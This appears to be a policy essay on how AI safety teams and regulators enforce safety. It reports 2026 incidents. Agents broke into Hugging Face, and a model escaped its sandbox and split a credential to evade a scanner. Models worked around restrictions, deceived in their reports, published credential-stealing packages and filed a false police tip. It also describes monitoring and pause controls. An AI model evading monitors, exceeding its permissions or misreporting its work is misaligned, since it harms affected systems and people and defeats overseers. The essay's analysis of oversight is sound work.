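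OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that this model couldn't, though it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

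OpenAI did use its framework: it ran tests and consulted its advisers. But it published its narrower reading in the safety report that came out with the model. Even if OpenAI had always meant that reading, outsiders learned of it only once the company needed it.

A similar question came up in July, after models that OpenAI was using internally broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Experts told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to have reached "critical", the framework's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but didn't answer Fortune's question about the rating. In August, a group of state attorneys general requested much more than the framework. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asked for all materials on earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models, how the company keeps its tests safe, and safety concerns and complaints. These records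 could show whether the framework had affected anyone's decisions.

### Signs of a working system

An outsider can look for evidence that would be expensive to produce just for show.

| Easy to display | Harder to fake |
|---|---|
| A written policy or published framework | A case in which the safety staff delayed something that a senior person wanted |
| Signatures and completed courses | What a randomly chosen researcher can say about the hazards of the work |
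| A passed audit | An audit in which outsiders chose whom to interview and arrived unannounced |
| Few recorded violations | Fewer repeat violations while staff keep reporting new problems |
| An explanation of why a rule didn't apply | An interpretation written before anyone knew which project it would affect |

None of these signs is conclusive. The threat to close a laboratory worked even at a university that had never closed one for safety reasons. An effective new system may also make an organization look worse at first, because people start to report what they used to hide.

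A regulator could ask an AI developer to describe the last three times its safety team wanted to delay a release or add a safeguard, and what happened each time. A company may honestly have none to report, but it should then be able to show the test results that satisfied the team, dated before the decision to release.

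## What an AI safety team can do short of blocking a launch

OpenAI last stopped a release over safety concerns in September 2026, when it cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. Cancelling a nearly finished model is expensive, so a safety team needs milder responses for most of the problems it finds.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a university safety committee is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. That committee can delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's safety concerns, according to an OpenAI progress update (2025). The chief executive and an appointed Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions under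 Anthropic's 2025 framework, and internal governance bodies made them under Google DeepMind's. At all three companies, the people who run the tests advise more senior people, who make the decision.

The table orders the responses roughly by how much each one interferes with a launch. This order is an inference, since none of these companies presents its responses as an enforcement pyramid. The last column and the entries marked with an asterisk are also inferences.

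| Response | Who decides | Known use | Cost to the safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice during design* | The product or research team* | None on record | Little, but the advice is easy to ignore |
| Written risk finding | Safety staff write it and the advisory group reviews it | OpenAI, for major releases | Staff time, and embarrassment if the finding is wrong |
| Further tests | Safety staff or the advisory group* | OpenAI, July 2026 | Computing time, and blame for the delay |
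| Conditional approval | Leadership | OpenAI, September 2026 | Checking that the conditions hold |
| Limits on users or tools | Leadership* | Anthropic, October 2026 | Less realistic tests |
| Limits on internal use | Leadership* | OpenAI, July 2026 | Complaints from colleagues who lose a tool |
| Referral to a board committee | The committee | None known, though the power exists | Strained relations with the executives above the team |
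| Blocked launch | Leadership or the board committee | OpenAI, September 2026 | Goodwill across the company |

Like Eastern's written scale, the frameworks base stronger measures more on the danger than on how cooperative people are. An AI company takes such measures mainly because a model has become more capable or has done badly in a test, however helpful its developers have been. A safety team could still be responsive in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense, for example by checking more closely on developers who ignored a condition last time, but would have to do so on its own initiative.

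### One failed test

Suppose a company plans to launch an AI agent in four weeks. In 4 of 200 test tasks, the agent opens files it was instructed to leave alone and doesn't mention this in its report to the user.

The tester first tells the product manager and suggests narrower default permissions. The manager can agree, which may end the matter, or say that users should set their own permissions.

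If the manager does nothing, the tester can put the finding in writing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's advisory group reviews written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before recommending whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. For this agent, the risk might be recorded as acceptable as long as customers keep sensitive files elsewhere, so someone would have to ask whether they do.

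The manager replies that engineers have rewritten the agent's instructions, and that it has since completed another 200 tasks without a failure. This is encouraging, but an agent that still failed 1.5 percent of the time would complete 200 tasks without a failure about once in twenty tries. At a million tasks a day, a 1.5 percent failure rate means 15,000 failures. The team needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure to be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, so it asks for more tests.

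Whether the launch waits for those tests depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A rule like that helps the safety team because an unfinished test then counts against the launch.

The larger test produces six failures, all on shared drives. The team recommends approving the launch on condition that the agent can't open shared drives. OpenAI set much stricter conditions for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release and launched the model that month.

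The company could also restrict who gets the agent or which tools it can use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably hindered mainly the evaluators themselves, since a test on an imitation of the web can miss what a model would do on the real one.

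By this time the company's engineers may have been using the agent for weeks, with access to more files than any customer would allow. The safety team should therefore ask about internal use as soon as it sees the first four failures, even though restricting colleagues is harder than writing a report.

The product manager may object that shared drives are the main reason customers want the agent. The dispute then goes to the advisory group and the leadership. A safety team that still disagrees could try appealing to the board's committee, but that would mean bypassing the executives who set its budget. If nobody accepts the condition and nobody can fix the fault, the remaining choice is whether to block the launch.

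### Taking a model away from colleagues

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a limit on internal use. OpenAI had given some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after recognizing a login credential, so the model split the credential in two to keep the scanner from detecting it.

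OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained it to remember instructions over longer periods. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because each step in a sequence can look harmless on its own. It restored limited access after waiting for evidence of a repair rather than accepting a promise. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by stepping back down the enforcement pyramid.

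The evidence was fairly thin, though. OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on the machine. It did no harm because it timed out. Also, when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether it was a false alarm, and the user wants the work finished.

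The safeguards didn't cover every use inside the company either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that no monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Like the precautions at Med Laboratory, limits on internal use can miss risks because people apply them where they expect trouble.

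### Pausing training

After the break-in, OpenAI went beyond restricting one model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses:

- The company stopped using its most advanced models in research computing clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
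- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it did smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

These measures were in some ways more severe than a blocked launch because they interrupted development. The top sanction at an AI company is therefore arguably a halt to training, just as the top sanction at a university is a halt to research. But an AI company can be more selective about what it stops. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its new secure systems first, whereas a university that closes a laboratory also stops the work that was being done carefully.

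OpenAI also began to require more monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because other work is unaffected. It is still a large recurring expense, and a safety team would have trouble getting a product team to accept it by persuasion alone.

### Cancelling a launch

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope of its task and the other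 testing whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

Comparing a model with its predecessor partly makes up for the lack of a precise specification for safety. A safety team that says "this is worse than what we already sell" has an easier case than one that must say how much deception is too much. But the method works only if the older model was acceptable, and it wouldn't stop a new model that was just as bad.

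Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A company with another model on the way loses less by dropping one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The release came in the middle of the month, so customers waited about two to six weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

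The case shows that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. Jain's public explanation doesn't make clear who made the decision, so the case doesn't show whether the safety staff could have stopped the launch against the leadership's wishes. A single cancelled model also doesn't show how many others OpenAI released over its safety team's objections.

### Automatic stops and vetoes

Stopping a training run takes courage, because a safety researcher has to interrupt senior colleagues and may turn out to be wrong. OpenAI has begun to reduce the need for that courage. Under the August rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so a pause could come an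 hour after the trouble starts, which is about how long the model that posted to GitHub needed to get out of its sandbox.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, goes further. OpenAI wants a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence that the risks are acceptable, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes how this should work:

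1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.

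Under the last rule, work stops if nobody signs off on it, just as a batch of medicine isn't released if a Qualified Person doesn't sign for it. Giving each reviewer a veto also makes it more likely that a doubtful run is stopped. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10 percent chance of objecting to such a run, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, they stop the run 27 percent of the time, but if they need a majority, they stop it only about 3 percent of the time. Real reviewers talk to one another and share a boss, so the gap would be smaller.

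At OpenAI, the person who runs the training is accountable for the safety case, and the company counts this in performance reviews. A possible bonus or promotion might hold a research leader's attention better than a signed statement held the attention of faculty at Eastern, but the guidelines were new in September and OpenAI was still putting them into practice.

By November OpenAI had added faster controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These controls suit hazards that a machine can recognize, but when a model leaves things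 out of its reports, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, someone still has to decide how much omission is acceptable.

### How responsible-AI staff persuade

Conversations between safety staff and product teams rarely leave a public record. The closest evidence comes from people who work on "responsible AI", mainly fairness and bias, at companies that use algorithms. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 of these people at 13 companies in finance, health care, entertainment and other industries, and asked what had led the companies to take the work more seriously.

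Every participant mentioned the fear of bad publicity. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing". Companies worried about even weak lawsuits because they might have to hand over embarrassing documents. Banks and health care companies cared particularly about losing customers' trust. One participant had learned that an outside adviser could get things done more easily than an employee. Nursing directors asked inspectors to insist on repairs for the same reason.

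These are mostly arguments about the company's interests, so they may not work when a risk falls on outsiders and nobody will trace it back to the company. Fear of publicity can also backfire. One participant's company did responsible-AI work but avoided anything visible, in case journalists criticized it for not doing enough. Generative AI made more people aware of the risks, but another participant thought enthusiasm for new products had grown faster.

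Ali and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Wang, Datta and Dickerson, identified several obstacles to this work: product launches overrode other concerns, ethics was hard to quantify, and frequent reorganizations destroyed what teams had learned. An AI safety team has at least as much trouble with launches, but its concerns are probably easier to quantify, since it can report, for example, that an agent opened forbidden files in 4 of 200 tasks.

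The interviews show which arguments staff remember as successful. Wang and her coauthors recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and asked about past successes, so they can't say how often the same arguments failed. Resources are also an indirect measure, because a company can hire more responsible-AI staff without changing the product it ships.

### Colleagues, shareholders and subordinates

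In some ways persuasion should work better at an AI company than at Eastern. Safety researchers and model developers often have the same training, unlike Eastern's coordinators and professors, and can check each other's results. Safety and product teams also deal with each other often, which favors cooperation in Scholz's model. With several launches in a few months, a product manager who misleads the safety team in September may need its approval again in October.

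But quick launches leave less time to test. Running the 3,000 tasks in the example might take a few days if the agent works fast, or a few weeks if each task lasts for hours and somebody has to read the results. A team that asks for this test at every launch will soon get the same reaction that Eastern's safety office got from the scientists.

Employees who own shares, possibly including safety staff, have a further reason to want a launch, though a large enough risk to the company can give them a reason to wait. Shares distort their judgment most when the company wouldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a delay would reduce a company's value by 1 percent, while launching now carries a 5 percent chance of a scandal that would reduce it by 30 percent. The expected loss from launching is 1.5 percent, so a shareholder should prefer to wait. If most of the harm fell on other people and the scandal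 reduced the company's value by only 10 percent, the expected loss would be 0.5 percent, and the same shareholder should want to launch.

Safety staff also depend on the company for their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had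 discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, and safety staff often know the most sensitive ones. But the dismissals may discourage others whichever account is true. A researcher who isn't sure whether the company would treat a frank conversation with an evaluator as a breach of policy will probably say less. This weakens one of the few sources of power internal enforcers have, the ability to draw on an outsider's authority. The company could help by writing down in advance what safety staff may tell evaluators and letting someone other than their managers judge disputes about it.

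### Models that stay inside the company

Blocking a launch protects customers, but employees can still use the model, and it may help build the next one. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that by November 2026, many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

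Anthropic's point is hard to dispute after the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Yet OpenAI's rules are weaker for internal use than for release. The processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones that might get around human oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, a critic welcomed its attention to internal deployment but objected that it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

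In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes the idea of making companies stop only when they can't show that a model is safe to deploy. Someone could steal a company's research methods even if the company never released a dangerous model, and waiting for a failed safety case may leave too little time to stop. Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the arguments will rest on judgment and commercial pressure will tend to win. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration. A weak safety case may still be better than none if somebody has to write down why the model is safe and a colleague has to attack those reasons, but Westover is right that it could become a stamp of approval.

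A limit on training addresses these objections more directly than a limit on launches. The early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development as well as deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November critics cited that decision as evidence against the company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

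A company can reasonably argue for dropping such a promise, since it may fall behind less careful competitors if it pauses alone. But a safety officer who could once tell an executive that the company had promised to stop under certain conditions now has to argue that stopping would be wise. OpenAI's two-week pause in August suggests that a company can withstand stopping some training on its own for a short time, though nobody knows whether it would do so for six months.

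## How far the pyramid fits public regulators of AI

The enforcement pyramid should fit public regulators better than it fits an AI safety team. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote mainly for governments, and a government can make every company stop training, whereas a company that stops on its own may lose ground to competitors. So far the European Union has moved slowly through the pyramid's lower levels, while the US government went almost straight to the top against Anthropic.

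### The steps that exist in law

| Regime | Lower steps | Middle steps | Top sanction | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Talks about compliance; formal requests for information | Evaluation of the model; binding commitments; required safeguards | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal or recall of the model | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks; incident reports | None | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | The governor ordered proposals for amending the reporting rules |
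| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols; incident reports | Assessment by a new state office | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenas; demands for testimony | Negotiated order | Penalties for breaking an order | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Requests to limit a release | Partial restoration of access | Suspension of access to a model | Suspension of two Anthropic models in June |

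The AI Act comes closest to a full pyramid. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has over general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself with access to the source code, and require a company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, take the model off the market. If the company offers commitments first, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

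Persuasion is the base of the pyramid. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

SB 53 provides almost no enforcement steps between asking a company to comply and suing it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and its related recommendations for California note that the state office that receives incident reports cannot require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report under SB 53. The maximum fine is also small. Christoph estimates that the EU's maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros, thousands of times California's maximum for one violation.

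New York's law has similar weaknesses. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, and that an office in the state's financial regulator would assess the developers. That office could supply the expertise California lacks, but neither state's law gives its regulator an express power to stop a model.

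The FTC has no special powers over AI safety, so it is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had opened its inquiry in the summer, and *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that it later demanded testimony from executives. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it, much as the EPA did with Eastern's consent decree. The order is a useful middle step, but it is hard to accuse a company of deceiving customers if it has promised them little about safety.

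### Four months on the lower steps

The AI Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

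By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On December 6 it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

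The office asked, found the answers inadequate and then demanded more, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The Commission was less faithful to their advice to keep threats in the background. In September, a spokesman told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

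Pace is a bigger problem. Between the start of September and mid-November, OpenAI released at least four models, while the Commission was still collecting information about what had happened in July. A regulator that takes longer to finish one step than a company takes to replace its model may be correcting a product that few people still use.

A recall may also miss the source of the danger. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so there was nothing to recall. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act doesn't cover testing because it exempts research. LawAI thinks the Act can still cover this incident, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on July 9, also took part. That argument wouldn't apply to a break-in that involved only internal models.

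### Starting at the top

The US government acted much faster in June. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* relays an Axios report that officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on June 12 and cited a national security threat without giving details. According to the same source, Anthropic had completed testing with the government before releasing the models.

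The order formally covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Two weeks later, the government let the company restore some access to Mythos 5 after the two sides worked together on the risks, according to Fortune (2026). On June 30, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted all the controls.

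Only the second half of this episode resembles the pyramid, because the government stepped down in stages as Anthropic cooperated. In the first half, Anthropic faced a demand that nobody had explained, which a company can't comply with. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding" over some security flaws. The company also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law.

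A secret threat can justify secrecy for a few days, but secrecy is harder to justify as a standing practice. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Companies may respond by being more careful, but they may also put their effort into staying on good terms with officials.

The government took a milder step when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, and OpenAI released the Sol version to the public within weeks. Such a restriction leaves the company with customers and a reason to cooperate, and gives the regulator time to learn.

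### A ban that covered only freeways

California's treatment of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, shows how a partial restriction can work. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

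The ban applied only where the cars had failed. Stopping the whole service might have made the roads less safe, since Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That average doesn't show that the cars can handle a closed freeway, so the state could accept the figure and still impose the ban. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

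Regulators could try something similar with AI models, for example by letting a company sell a chatbot but not an agent that can run code on outside systems. The Commerce Department's order was also partial on paper, but Anthropic had no way to separate the users it covered from the rest, whereas a car can detect whether it is on a freeway. A regulator that wants middle steps for AI would have to make companies build equivalent controls in advance, such as verified customer accounts and separate switches for a model's riskier tools.

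### Do companies tell regulators in time?

Persuasion depends on information that cooperative companies are supposed to provide. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a lot. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which involved roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack.

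But the people affected sometimes learned of an incident only months later. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the prime minister, who considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026).

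Cooperation would survive a delay of two or three months in Scholz's model, where even yearly rounds can be short enough to sustain it. But a government that learns of a break-in three months later has lost the chance to limit the damage. Friendlier relations with the company can shorten only part of the delay, because the company can't report a break-in that its own monitoring has missed.

The disclosures were also selective. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI didn't tell the AI Office about this and hasn't said whether it told the office about the Australian breach.

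OpenAI may not have broken the law. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but its definition covers harms such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious harm to property, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. California's SB 53 requires a company to report that it has lost control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. LawAI points out that the law also creates an odd incentive to assess risk less, because companies must send the state summaries of whatever risk assessments they do on internal models.

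LawAI would replace these judgments with a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also suggests lighter enforcement for companies that report everything, as in aviation. This would suit responsive regulation, but companies could earn the lighter treatment by reporting small incidents and keeping quiet about large ones, so the regulator needs other sources of information. In the nursing homes Ayres and Braithwaite studied, employees tipped off the inspectors, and the AI Office has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

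### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could learn about problems before they become incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

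OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements meet some of tripartism's requirements. The evaluators know the technology and don't answer to the executives whose models they examine. Being present often may also help them, as it helped Eastern's health physicists, who heard about problems that yearly inspectors missed.

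The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence and authority. A bank can't choose its government examiner or end the arrangement, and the examiner's findings can lead to penalties. An essay published by LawAI argues that overseers chosen by AI developers have an unavoidable conflict of interest and no authority to impose meaningful consequences. An evaluator who wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks for a favorable report.

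Redaction is a smaller problem if someone else can see what the company removed. A government could require companies to send it the full report while the public gets the redacted one. ARI's blueprint goes further by having government examiners do all the checking at first. If a market of accredited private verifiers develops, each company would eventually choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another, so a company that chose a lenient verifier would still be checked by the other.

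### Conditions for and against persuasion

The small number of AI companies is a great advantage for a responsive enforcer. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe. That is roughly one for each company that received an information request, whereas California's cooperative milk inspectors had 63 sites each. The same AI Office staff can therefore deal with the same companies repeatedly and remember which ones kept their word.

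The European Commission already treats AI companies differently according to how they behave. Companies that signed its voluntary Code of Practice can expect more trust from it, and those that didn't, including Meta, more questions. Signing is easy, so the extra trust should depend on what a company does afterwards.

Staff numbers overstate how much expertise regulators have. Christoph notes that few independent people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. He also cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Without qualified evaluators, a regulator has to take the company's word for what a test means. An open letter described by Uuk urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims and to use the "full escalation ladder".

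Political swings make it uncertain whether a regulator will keep its powers, so companies have less reason to build a record of cooperation with an agency they expect to outlast. On Scholz's California figures, a 40 percent chance that the regulator will lose its powers before the next round is enough to make evasion the better choice for a firm that values a payoff in the next round at 80 percent of the same payoff now.

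Governments can also use severe powers for purposes other than safety. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department excluded the company as a "supply chain risk". A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but a divided appeals court upheld the exclusion in a related case. Whichever court was right, companies that saw this dispute may hesitate to tell the same government about their models' faults.

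A more basic difficulty is that responsive regulation assumes a company that decides to comply can do so. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this assumption fails for autonomous AI, because the people responsible for an agent may be unable to predict or control what it does. They write mainly about businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, and conclude that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective. AI developers have the same trouble with their own agents. In Kagan and Scholz's terms, a company can be a good political citizen and still be incompetent at controlling its models.

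With so few companies, a regulator that starts with persuasion may face only a handful of first failures. These would be tolerable if they resembled the RubyGems incident, but not if one of them helped somebody make a biological weapon.

### Licences and fixed limits

Licensing would make a company show that a model is safe enough before using or selling it, much as a batch of medicine needs a Qualified Person's signature. The regulator could also attach conditions to the licence. For example, California can restrict Waymo to city streets because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate.

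ARI's blueprint does not propose a general licence, but it would require companies to halt development or deployment while a dispute over a safeguard is unresolved. It would also let named senior officials order an emergency halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under such a rule, the June order against Anthropic would have lapsed on June 15 unless officials had gone to court to defend it.

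A fixed limit is stricter than the pyramid, because it applies however cooperative a company is. In an essay discussed by LawAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development, as part of a deal between the United States and China. Companies often say they would slow down if their competitors did, and a limit that binds everyone would remove that excuse. The regulator also would not have to judge anyone's motives.

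Critics reply that licensing tends to protect the companies it regulates. An article listed by LawAI argues that approval schemes keep out new competitors and come to reflect the industry's influence more than the social cost. It argues for strict liability instead, under which a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took care. Courts can then award damages without first settling how dangerous AI will become, and the people who know the technology best choose the precautions.

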